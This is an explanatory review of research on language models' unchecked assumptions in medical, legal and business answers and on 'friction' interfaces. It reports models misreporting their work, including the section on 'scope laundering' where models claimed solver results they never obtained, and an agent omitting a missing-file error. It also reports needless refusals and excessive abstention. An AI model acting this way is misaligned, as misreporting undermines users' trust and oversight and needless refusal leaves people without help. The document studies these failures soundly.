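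Not every omission in the NOHARM study reflects a hidden assumption or a gap in knowledge. Many concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model might not have considered part of the request. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. The researchers caution that their rates describe a selected set of cases and not real patients.

The study also couldn't test whether models notice missing information, because the researchers added details to unclear cases so that every case contained enough to support a recommendation. Each model gave one reply and couldn't ask questions. Real consultations between doctors and specialists often also involve looking through the patient's records.

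### Doctors working with a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US doctors, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases. They could use the internet but no AI for two cases, consult GPT-5.4 for two, and use any resource for the other two. The researchers graded these plans the same way as the models' plans.

Access to AI modestly improved the doctors' plans, but doctors with AI still scored lower than many AI systems alone. Some doctors hardly used the model, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. They also left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything the model recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's.

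These doctors seem to have accepted too little of the model's advice, whereas people in the experiments with film questions and puzzles accepted too much. The difference may come from the doctors' expertise, the quality of the advice or the effort of writing a complete plan. The trial doesn't show how well doctors would detect bad advice, because the researchers gave them one of the strongest models available and didn't plant errors in its replies.

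The result is good evidence that current models can match or exceed general doctors at writing plans for this kind of case, but weaker evidence that they would treat patients better. More complete plans score higher, and a busy doctor may not write down a routine follow-up visit that a model lists. Eight language models had also suggested the actions that the physicians rated, which could favour plans written by models. OpenAI's models still scored highest when Claude or Gemini did the grading, so the graders don't seem to have simply preferred their own developer's models.

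### The harm that caution can do

A model that declines to answer avoids giving wrong advice, but the patient may then go without help. Wu and colleagues estimated the resulting harm by grading an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. The rate would be lower for minor complaints, since a doctor had found each of these cases difficult enough to consult a specialist. But because withholding advice can do this much harm, abstention can't be the standard response to uncertainty in medicine.

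Sending everyone to hospital isn't safe either. In the researchers' simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, appropriate care includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Referral to an emergency department and unnecessary advanced imaging both count as harmful actions, so a model that recommended them just in case would lose points. The ratings cover only medical harm to the patient, not the expense or the delay for other patients.

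More information about the patient doesn't always help. When Shin and colleagues added each patient's age, sex, race and insurance to the radiology report, the odds of an inadequate answer rose by 11%. The effect was small and barely reached statistical significance, but it is a reason to ask only for details that could change the advice.

Some ways to reduce omissions don't involve asking the patient anything. In the NOHARM study, prompting for a complete plan improved the general language models but made the clinical tools slightly worse, perhaps because their developers had already given them suitable instructions. Having a second model review the plan also helped if the reviewer was strong, and combining models from different developers worked better than having a model review its own work.

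## Unchecked assumptions in law and analysis

A legal answer can depend on where the user lives, today's date and who the other party is. People also often base legal questions on a case they only half remember. Someone who knows Ruth Bader Ginsburg for her dissents might ask why she dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, though she joined the majority.

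Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, wrote three possible replies to this question. The table paraphrases them.

| Reply | What it tells the user | What the user now believes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | She thought the states should decide marriage policy. | She dissented, for that reason. |
| Refusing | The model cannot discuss Supreme Court opinions without a case citation. | She dissented. |
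| Correcting | She joined the majority, and the dissenters were Roberts, Scalia, Thomas and Alito. | She did not dissent. |

The refusal contains no false statement about the case, but it does not correct the mistake. It also gives a poor reason, because the question makes clear which case the user means.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Ask Practical Law AI, a research tool that Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers. The tool did not correct a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in a case, and it added more false information about the case.

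### A real rule in the wrong case

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging legal answers by whether each important claim has a "warrant". A claim has one if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is still in force, and carries as much legal authority as the answer gives it. They separately judge whether the model chose the right kind of response, such as answering, asking for a fact, or correcting a premise.

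In one example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer "yes" and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who reads that answer 40 days after the judgment might give up an appeal they still have time to file.

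The same "yes" would be correct if the opponent were a private company. Both replies depend on the assumption that the ordinary rule applies, but the assumption does harm only in the case against the agency. The user had already named the agency in that case, so the model didn't need to ask anything.

Another user says that their landlord won't repair the heating and asks how many days they have to file a claim. The model can't safely give a single number because the deadline depends on the place, the type of claim and perhaps the date when the tenant gave notice. Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer a reply that explains the usual steps for requesting a repair and asks for the location and the date of notice. Unlike a plain refusal, this gives the tenant some help immediately.

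The researchers wrote all 18 replies in their trial themselves, three for each of six questions, and labelled the 42 important claims in them. The trial shows how the labels work, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. To measure that, they propose a test with 250 questions, which they estimate would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

### Dissents and overrulings that never happened

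*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of false premises in law. The team asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 two kinds of question about real American cases. Some were about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. Others were about the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. A model failed if it supplied the requested information.

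The models often accepted false premises, especially in questions about an overruling. Llama 2 almost always rejected them, but partly by luck. It often answered that the case or the judge did not exist, when both were real and only the dissent was made up. Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as successes, but noted that the same tendency made Llama 2 worse at questions with true premises.

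The team also found that all four models were overconfident about legal questions. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but its calibration error was 19 points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2. So when GPT-4 was wrong, its confidence was more likely than PaLM 2's to mislead the user. All four models are now several generations old.

Magesh and colleagues then tested tools built for lawyers. These tools search a legal database and give the retrieved text to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The companies selling the tools had advertised this method as avoiding or nearly eliminating invented answers. The team copied 40 questions word for word from existing legal question sets and wrote or adapted another 162. They registered all 202 publicly before the main test and had people with legal training grade the replies.

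Between 17 and 33% of the time, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave answers containing a false statement or a false claim about what a source supports. Retrieval helped, since GPT-4 without a database did worse. The comparison slightly favours the commercial tools, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

Only 22 of the 202 questions had deliberately false premises, and accuracy was higher on these than on any other kind. This does not show that legal tools handle false premises well. One of these questions concerned the idea that a pedestrian steals by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels. Few real users make mistakes that strange, and a model may reject them more easily than a plausible error about how a judge voted.

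Outdated law is a more realistic source of false premises. In another trial, the LexisNexis tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. But the same tool corrected a subtle mistake in a question that assumed an old reading of the time limit for lawsuits by employees punished for reporting fraud against the government. The tool explained the mistake and cited the updated law.

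### False premises about Islamic law

More recent models differ greatly in how often they accept false legal premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions based on 38 texts from seven schools of Islamic law. Fifty-one questions contained a deliberate error, such as the wrong author, period or school for a book.

One question concerned the salam contract, in which a buyer pays in advance for goods to be delivered later. According to the jurist Abu Hanifa, the contract must specify six things, but the question asked for the full list of eight. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, and repeated the false number when it advised the user to check the exact eight conditions in the legal texts.

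The table shows how often each model accepted the false premises, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted without examples | Accepted with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 73% |
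| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 86% |

When given examples, five of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, though the paper's abstract says six. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the examples made models more willing to accept false premises. The evidence for this is weak, because the nine models together accepted only 16 more premises out of 459, and Grok-4 accounted for seven of those 16.

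Models with higher overall scores on Islamic law also accepted fewer false premises, with a correlation of −0.87. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the questions with false premises also counted towards the overall score. Still, a link is plausible, since rejecting a wrong author requires knowledge of who wrote the book. The team therefore recommends training on more Islamic legal texts rather than relying on better prompts.

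The models rarely declined questions that they couldn't answer correctly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5 answered an average of 68% of questions correctly across 13 kinds of task, and it declined only one of the 718 questions. None of the nine models declined more than about 4% of the questions, averaged the same way.

### When the document is wrong

A user can correct a model's knowledge by giving it the relevant law, but the model's answer then depends on that text being right. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models answer when the text is wrong. They had a language model write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered without documents, then with the correct documents, then with altered ones. The alterations changed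 details such as dates or exceptions in ways that pointed to a wrong answer.

The table gives accuracy for four of the models. The last two columns show a similar test with questions from medical exams.

| Model | EU law: no documents | EU law: correct documents | EU law: altered documents | Medicine: correct text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 90% | 19% |
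| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 86% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 64% | 12% |

Most of the models did worse with altered legal texts than random guessing among the four options, which would score 25%. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 88% when all the passages were correct to 36% when the researchers altered only a fifth of them.

The prompt allowed the models to ignore a text that seemed misleading, so Molfetta and colleagues treat these results as excessive deference to authority. That interpretation is somewhat unfair, because the team designed the questions so that nobody could answer them without reading the documents. A lawyer who received a skilfully altered regulation would probably be misled too, unless they compared it with the official version. The results are better evidence that a legal tool needs a trustworthy source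 of texts than that models reason badly about those texts.

The data don't fully support the team's further claims that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine and that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones. Four of the seven models scored even lower on altered medical texts than on altered legal ones. Llama 3.1 8B resisted altered legal texts better than the largest models, but it comes from a different developer and had different training. Within model families, the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one (20% against 18%), and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same.

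### Why courts mostly catch invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite 2026 Reuters reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised for AI hallucinations in a court filing, and that a prosecutor in Georgia faced discipline over AI errors in a murder case. Public trackers by Damien Charlotin and the Polaris Lab record many similar incidents. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues.

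These incidents are a poor guide to how often lawyers accept a model's unchecked assumptions. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but that check doesn't catch other errors.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | Look up the source |
| Real source, false description | Westlaw's AI tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided | Read the source |
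| Real rule, wrong situation | The 30-day limit in a case against a federal agency | Compare the rule's conditions with the facts |
| Accepted premise | Reasons for Ginsburg's dissent | Check the question as well as the answer |

Asking a model whether a case is real isn't a reliable substitute for looking it up. The models Dahl and colleagues tested tended to answer yes whether or not the case existed.

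A model can often determine whether a court's decision supports a claim if it has the decision's full text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it didn't address. The hardest claims to reject mentioned a relevant earlier case that the decision never cited. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted 49% of the unaddressed claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted less than 4%. The test may slightly favor Gemini, because the researchers also used that model to prepare it.

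Some of the failures are debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under a section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. The claim being tested was that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section does prohibit this, as Demir and Canbaz acknowledge, but they count the claim as unsupported because the decision doesn't say so. A lawyer checking a quotation would want this strictness, but the plain description would be more useful to a client who asked what the case was about.

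### What a contract leaves undetermined

People interpreting a contract also add things it doesn't say. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied how often language models do this. They took confidentiality agreements from an existing dataset and asked the models whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or was left undetermined by it.

Formal logic gives these answers exact meanings. Let P be the passage and H the statement. A program called a solver first looks for a possible situation in which P is true and H is false. If there isn't one, H follows from P. The solver then looks for a situation in which both are true. If there isn't one, P contradicts H. If both situations are possible, P leaves H undetermined.

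Suppose an agreement says that the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This passage doesn't determine whether the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The parties could have settled the purpose in a phone call and never written it down, in which case the passage would allow a use that the agreement doesn't state. Most readers would probably conclude that only stated purposes are allowed, but to do so they must assume that the agreement names the purpose.

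People make such assumptions too. When the team relabelled part of the dataset by this strict standard, they changed 71 labels from "follows from the contract" to "undetermined", and another 18 from "contradiction" to "undetermined". Even with written rules, the two new annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the contract or was undetermined.

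The final test had 610 items, about 48% of them undetermined. The next table shows how often five models gave a definite answer to the undetermined items when the researchers asked only for a label. The percentages come from combining the researchers' error rates with the share of undetermined items.

| Model | Definite answers to undetermined items |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52% |
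| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% |

Most of these errors were answers that the statement followed from the contract. The models were adding assumptions despite instructions in the prompt to rely only on the text and not to assume legal knowledge or ordinary business practice.

Some of those assumptions were sensible. One passage covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Under the strict label, this leaves open whether confidential information may include spoken information, because the passage doesn't mention speech. A model that answers yes is assuming something hardly any lawyer would question. Treating that assumption as an error is useful for studying logic, but stating it in a legal memo would waste the reader's time. By contrast, the outcome of a dispute could depend on the assumption about the agreement's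 purpose.

The team then tried to make the assumptions visible. Each model translated the passage and the statement into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 worked out the answer. This was more cautious but less accurate. With Claude's translations, the solver was right 75% of the time, compared with 83% when Claude judged the translated logic itself. For the other four models, the solver was right 42 to 60% of the time. (The detailed solver errors for Claude add up to only 12%, so these figures need some caution.)

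The solver can only work with the translation it receives, and many translations were faulty. More than a quarter of Llama's programs still didn't work after three attempts at repair. Other translations added rules that the contract didn't contain. One passage required each party to return materials on request, and its translation added permissions and obligations that would continue after the agreement ended. A formal proof based on that translation would look rigorous but depend on an invented clause.

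The models also reported results that the solver did not produce. When the researchers asked the models to answer by running the solver on the logic, they sometimes said that a claim followed or was contradicted when the real solver returned "undetermined". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS to 53% for Qwen, or 29% for Qwen excluding programs that didn't work. A model that can't run the program should say so. These replies instead presented an informal guess as the result of a calculation, so the user had less reason to check the assumptions behind it.

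### Four answers to one question about revenue

Business questions have the same problem, even when the data are accurate and the calculation is simple. Suppose that in December a manager asks an assistant, "What was our revenue last quarter?" The company's financial year starts in February, so its last complete financial quarter was August to October. The last complete calendar quarter was July to September. Revenue could also mean either gross sales or sales after refunds.

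The company's invented figures, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Month | Gross sales | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| July | 400 | 20 |
| August | 420 | 30 |
| September | 450 | 40 |
| October | 530 | 80 |

To answer the manager's question, the assistant must write a database query. The query needs a date range and a quantity to add up, and the question specifies neither.

| Reading | Dates in the query | What the query adds up | Answer |
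|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter, gross | 1 July to 30 September | `amount` | $1.27 million |
| Calendar quarter, net | 1 July to 30 September | `amount - refund` | $1.18 million |
| Financial quarter, gross | 1 August to 31 October | `amount` | $1.40 million |
| Financial quarter, net | 1 August to 31 October | `amount - refund` | $1.25 million |

The highest answer is 19% above the lowest. All four queries run without an error, and a colleague who checked the arithmetic would find no mistakes. Only someone who knows what the manager meant can tell which query is right.

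The choice between gross and net sales can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose gross sales rose 3% from $1.36 million in the previous quarter, while net sales fell 4% from $1.30 million. An assistant that reports only "revenue grew 3%" leaves out a rise in refunds that the manager would probably want to know about.

The assistant could ask which reading the manager wants, but it is usually better here to state the assumption, as in "$1.25 million, after refunds, for August to October." This adds only a few words, and the manager will recognise immediately whether it is the right figure. Under the earlier formula, stating an assumption is better when the user is likely to catch an error. The assistant might also find the company's definition of revenue in its documentation or last quarter's report, which would make the assumption more likely to be right without asking the manager for anything.

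Asking the user makes more sense if the figure will go straight into a public filing or another program, where the stated assumption may go unread. Training can teach a model to ask, but the model that Li, Wu and Meng trained on financial tables also asked many needless questions.

### Obstacles that an agent doesn't mention

An agent carrying out a long task can also make assumptions about the data halfway through. If October's sales file is missing, the query for the financial quarter will still run, but it will return net revenue of $800,000 instead of $1.25 million. The error comes from the missing data, so the manager can't correct it by clarifying the request. The agent has to report that it couldn't find the file.

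Failing to report that a file would not open is in one respect worse than an ordinary silent assumption, because the agent has the error message in its record of the task. A model choosing between gross and net revenue, by contrast, may not detect that there was a choice. Repeating the error message in the final report would add a few seconds of reading for the user.

### The key assumptions check

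Intelligence analysts have a procedure for finding assumptions like these, which *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government guide to analytic methods, calls the key assumptions check. The analysts write down their current conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including anything unstated. They then ask why each item must be true and under what conditions it might not be. The key assumptions are the items the conclusion depends on, and the analysts note what new information would undermine them.

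The guide illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators looked for a lone man in a white van. Listing their assumptions would have shown, for example, that the evidence for the van was much weaker than the evidence for a sniper. The police eventually arrested two people who had been using a blue car.

For the conclusion that revenue fell by 4%, the check would list three assumptions: the manager means the financial quarter, refunds count against revenue, and the data for October are complete. A one-line answer should mention the last two, because revenue rose if refunds are not counted against it, and the conclusion is worthless if the October data are incomplete.

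A language model can easily write such a list, but it may leave out the assumption that matters, because it can list only the assumptions it recognises. It may also fail to act on the list. The engineering agent described earlier labelled the values it had assumed but still did not ask about some of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the key assumptions in a contract. When the text leaves a claim undetermined, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra statements that would settle it, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the earlier example, the lawyer would check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which could be done by searching the document for one clause instead of reviewing the whole chain of reasoning. The team has not yet tested this method, and it would still depend on the model translating the contract correctly.

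## Friction that makes people and models reconsider

The key assumptions check deliberately slows analysts down, and designers of chat systems have tried to build similar friction into ordinary conversations. Some have the model write something that prompts people to think again, while others build the friction into the interface, for example by locking part of the assistant until the user has done some work.

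A model's remark helps only if it concerns the right assumption and somebody takes it seriously. The drawback of a locked interface is that it also affects users who have already thought carefully.

### Five ways a model can slow a conversation

*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of "positive friction", meaning deliberate moves that slow an interaction to get a better result later. Its examples come from conversations about travel bookings and household tasks.

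| Type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States a belief that the speaker is relying on | "I assume you mean the center of town." |
| Reflective pause | Signals doubt or a change of plan | "Let me think" |
| Reinforcement | Repeats an earlier statement | Giving the number of guests and nights in three messages in a row |
| Overspecification | Adds detail that nobody asked for | Reporting "i cleaned the mug" to someone who can see it |
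| Probing | Asks a question | "Which drawer should I open?" |

Revealing an assumption means stating it, and probing includes asking clarifying questions. The other three types don't always count as friction in the sense used so far, since a speaker can pause or repeat a detail without making anyone reconsider. The types also overlap. For example, "I think the mug is clean?" both asks a question and reveals an assumption. When engineering students labelled the same conversations, their highest agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

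The team then told a model to use three of these types in two simulated tasks. In one, it booked hotels, restaurants and the like for a user. In the other, it did household chores in a text-based environment.

| Friction in the prompt | Bookings that met every requirement | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Assumption reveal | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Probing | 59.9% | 59.0% |
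| Overspecification | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

In the booking task, overspecification helped more than any other single type of friction. The model mostly used it to repeat all the user's requirements when it confirmed a booking, which gives the user a chance to spot a mistake. Conversations averaged 4.8 turns both without friction and with all three types. Like a stated assumption, this kind of friction therefore gave the user some extra reading but no extra messages.

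In the household task, questions helped most. They also cut the average number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1, presumably because the agent could ask the user about things it would otherwise have had to search for. But the agent without friction couldn't talk to the user at all, which means that much of this gain comes simply from being able to converse.

The agent completed fewer household tasks when it used all three types than when it stayed silent. İnan and colleagues suspect this happened because the test limited the number of steps. Every remark used up a step, and the agent spent an average of 13.2 steps talking, compared with 8.5 when it only asked questions. The limit is specific to this test, but real users also run out of time and patience.

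A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user in both tasks. It processes every message in full, whereas a real user might skim or get annoyed, so the results probably overstate how much a real user would gain from a repeated list of requirements.

### Asking a group to look again

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to create friction in a group that is working on a problem. The model focuses on a particular disagreement and tries to make the members think again without giving them the answer.

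One of the tasks is a well-known logic puzzle. The group sees four cards showing, say, D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is useless, because nothing on its back could break the rule.

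One member might want to turn over the 4 while another objects that the rule allows any letter behind it. Nath and colleagues call this a frictive state, in which one participant believes a claim that matters to the task and another sees evidence against it. They call the state functionally frictive if the conflict delays the group or puts it at serious risk of failing. A friction intervention is a remark that leads the group back to the evidence, and it need not take a side. Here the model might ask, "What could be on the back of the 4 that would break the rule?"

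This definition covers an unchecked assumption only when the participants disagree about it. If a user assumes that naproxen and ibuprofen can be taken together, the model can raise a conflict if it has learned otherwise, but not if it shares the assumption. Likewise, a group whose members all want to turn over the 4 is not in a frictive state, although it needs help more than a group that is arguing about it.

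### How the framework trains a model

In DeliData, a collection of 500 group conversations about the card puzzle, groups averaged only about 3.5 remarks that prompted others to reason. Because such remarks are rare, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o read short stretches of conversation, describe any frictive state, write several possible interventions and score them from 1 to 10. They paired better interventions with worse ones, then expanded the set to 68,618 pairs by swapping in other cards of the same kind, such as a 6 for a 4. The second task, in which three people work out the weights of coloured blocks, had only ten real conversations, so they also had GPT-4o generate new ones.

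Each training example has four parts: the conversation so far (x), a description of the frictive state (φ), the better intervention (f_w) and the worse one (f_l). The method compares the model being trained, π_θ, with a fixed reference model, π_ref, which has learned only to imitate good interventions. It computes

ΔR = log[π_θ(f_w | φ, x) / π_ref(f_w | φ, x)] − log[π_θ(f_l | φ, x) / π_ref(f_l | φ, x)].

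The first logarithm shows how much more probable the better intervention has become since training began, and the second shows the same for the worse one. ΔR is therefore positive when training has shifted the model towards the better intervention. ΔR′ is the same quantity with φ left out, so that the model sees the conversation but not the description of the conflict. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

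loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))².

The constant β sets how far the model should move away from the reference. If β = 5, ΔR = 0.08 and ΔR′ = 0.04, the loss is (1 − 5 × 0.12)² = 0.4² = 0.16. A ΔR of 0.08 means that, given the description of the conflict, the odds of the better intervention against the worse one have risen by about 8%.

The loss would be zero if ΔR and ΔR′ added up to 1/β, or 0.2. A sum of 0.28 overshoots this target and again gives a loss of 0.16, so the model has no reason to push the two interventions ever further apart. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. In practice, Nath and colleagues found that a β of 5 or lower soon made the model worse.)

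Using both terms seems to matter. With ΔR alone, the loss is essentially that of an existing method called IPO, and a version trained this way beat IPO in only 54% of comparisons on the card task. The version trained with both terms won 80%. The finished model receives only the conversation up to the point where it intervenes, so nobody has to describe the conflict to it.

### Win rates without a working group

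GPT-4o judged the interventions on the card task. It preferred those from the model trained with the new framework over the reference model's 75.7% of the time. For the model trained with DPO, a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, the figure was 70.8%. When a smaller reward model compared the two methods directly, the new framework won 75.6% of the time.

On the block task, the framework's lead over DPO was large in simulated conversations (91.5% against 82.9%). In transcripts of real groups, which are full of broken sentences and false starts, the lead was too small to be reliable (90.9% against 89.0%).

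The judges were not independent, because GPT-4o had also written and scored the training examples, and the reward model was trained on those scores. Two people who reviewed 50 pairs from each task agreed closely about which intervention was better on the card task and moderately on the block task, so the scores are not arbitrary. The main weakness of the evaluation is that no group ever read the interventions, so GPT-4o's ratings of how thought-provoking they were don't show whether they would change anyone's mind.

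The evaluation also provides little evidence about timing, because the model had to write the remarks but not decide when to make them. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and that a poorly trained model could mislead the group or change the subject, as some of the models they trained with other methods did. A question can also contain a false premise. For example, "Should we turn over the 4 or the D?" suggests that one of them would be useful, although neither is. The researchers propose letting the model intervene only when a separate program detects that the task is at risk, or at most once every few remarks.

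### Partners who ignore or change the advice

A good intervention can still fail if the group misunderstands it. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, give an example from the card puzzle. The model suggests turning over an odd card but doesn't say to leave the even card alone. The group had planned to turn over A and 4, so it follows the advice by adding the 7. Its answer is still wrong because the 4 is unnecessary.

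The three researchers model such situations as a modified-action Markov decision process, in which other parties can change an agent's actions before they take effect. They prove that DPO and IPO train an agent as if its words will have exactly the intended effect. The newer framework's loss has no term for the partners' response either, so the proof doesn't explain why that framework should do better.

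To test the methods, the researchers placed each trained model in simulated groups for 50 conversations per task. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the other members. In a second version, the researchers told these members to acknowledge each intervention but not to act on it.

| Training method | Correct card answers, ordinary partners | Correct card answers, partners told not to act on advice |
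|---|---|---|
| Frictional Agent Alignment Framework | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Imitating single interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% |

The framework did best in both versions. On the block task with ordinary partners, its groups ended up with slightly fewer correct shared beliefs than DPO's groups, but only 7% of their shared beliefs were wrong, compared with 17% for DPO's groups.

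Oddly, most of the methods did better when the partners were told to disregard the advice. The team suggests that these partners kept returning to the same claims and gradually settled on the right ones. The instruction may instead have protected them from bad advice. The team didn't include a group without an intervening model, which would have helped to settle this. The results therefore show which training method did best, but not whether intervening was better than not intervening.

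The results may also be less precise than reported. The team gives a margin of about one percentage point. If each of the 50 conversations counted once as right or wrong, the margin would be about seven points, which is as large as the framework's lead over DPO with ordinary partners.

*The Generative Friction Trilogy*, a 2026 dissertation that builds on this work, concludes that even the best interventions fail unless partners respond suitably. Its method therefore trains the partners too, rewarding them for completing the task and for responding the same way when irrelevant features of an intervention change. Partners trained this way did better than leading general-purpose models.

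This approach suits teams of AI systems, but a chat service can't retrain its users. It may still help when the user raises the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up most of its correct answers when told that it was wrong, and this kind of training might teach it to weigh an objection on its merits.

### Conflicts that nobody has noticed

Two people can also hold conflicting beliefs without realising it. In the map task, a classic experiment on conversation, one person describes a route to another who has a slightly different map. In one case, the speaker's map showed two parked vans and the listener's showed only the lower one. When the speaker said to go to the parked van, meaning the upper one, the listener headed for the lower one.

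Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, tested whether language models could spot such problems. They report that all three models did better when they saw one person's map than when they saw both, but the detailed results for one of them, Qwen 3.6, show this only for the speaker's map. When it judged whether a description was ambiguous, its F1 score was 0.95 with the speaker's map, 0.63 with both maps and 0.17 with the listener's map. On the harder question of whether the two people meant the same landmark, the scores were 0.41, 0.37 and 0.11.

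The advantage thus came from the speaker's map, probably because a duplicate landmark is easy to see on it. Like a model with information about only one film of *Annie*, the listener had no sign of the ambiguity.

More friction doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. In another game where each player sees only part of the scene, Zhu and colleagues note that failed conversations contained more hedging than successful ones. The players may have hedged because they were already confused, but the amount of hedging is a poor measure of how well a conversation is going.

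### Making people think before they see the answer

An interface can slow people down without detecting a conflict first. The best-known example is "cognitive forcing functions", which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied in 2021. These make people reason about a problem before they see an AI's recommendation. Su, Rimell and colleagues recount in *Who Thinks First* (2026) that they can reduce overreliance on wrong advice but often make a system less pleasant to use. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues report in *Drag or Traction* (2026) that the versions that worked got the worst ratings.

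A fixed delay is simpler to build, but it holds up people who have already done their thinking, and it can't make the others start. Its effect also seems to depend on how much time people have. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could hurt when they had enough.

Su and colleagues designed a lock that opens based on what the user has done instead of after a set time. In their system, Engage-to-Unlock, a writing assistant based on Gemini 3.1 Pro starts in a mode that offers guidance but won't write the text. A mode that does write text becomes available once a language model judges that the user's draft contains a position and at least one argument for it.

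The team tested the system with 398 people, who wrote an essay about the four-day working week using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, a second had a standard chatbot from the start, and a third used Engage-to-Unlock. In a fourth group, each person's writing mode was set to unlock after the same amount of time as it had for someone in the third group, regardless of what the person had written. This time-matched group was meant to separate the effect of engagement from that of waiting.

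Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-generated passages about the same sources without help from AI. Four of the passages either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| Group | Writing (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Share of essay copied from AI | Flaws found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (99 people) | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 | – | – |
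| Standard chatbot (98) | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 47% | 38% |
| Engage-to-Unlock (107) | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 | 27% | 44% |
| Time-matched (94) | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 25% | 45% |

People who used Engage-to-Unlock spent almost five minutes longer writing than those who used the standard chatbot, but almost five minutes less checking, so the total time was the same. They reported more effort, but the team found no significant difference in frustration or in how much the assistant disrupted their work. This is good evidence against the complaint that friction always takes extra time, at least when people write about a subject and then check claims about it.

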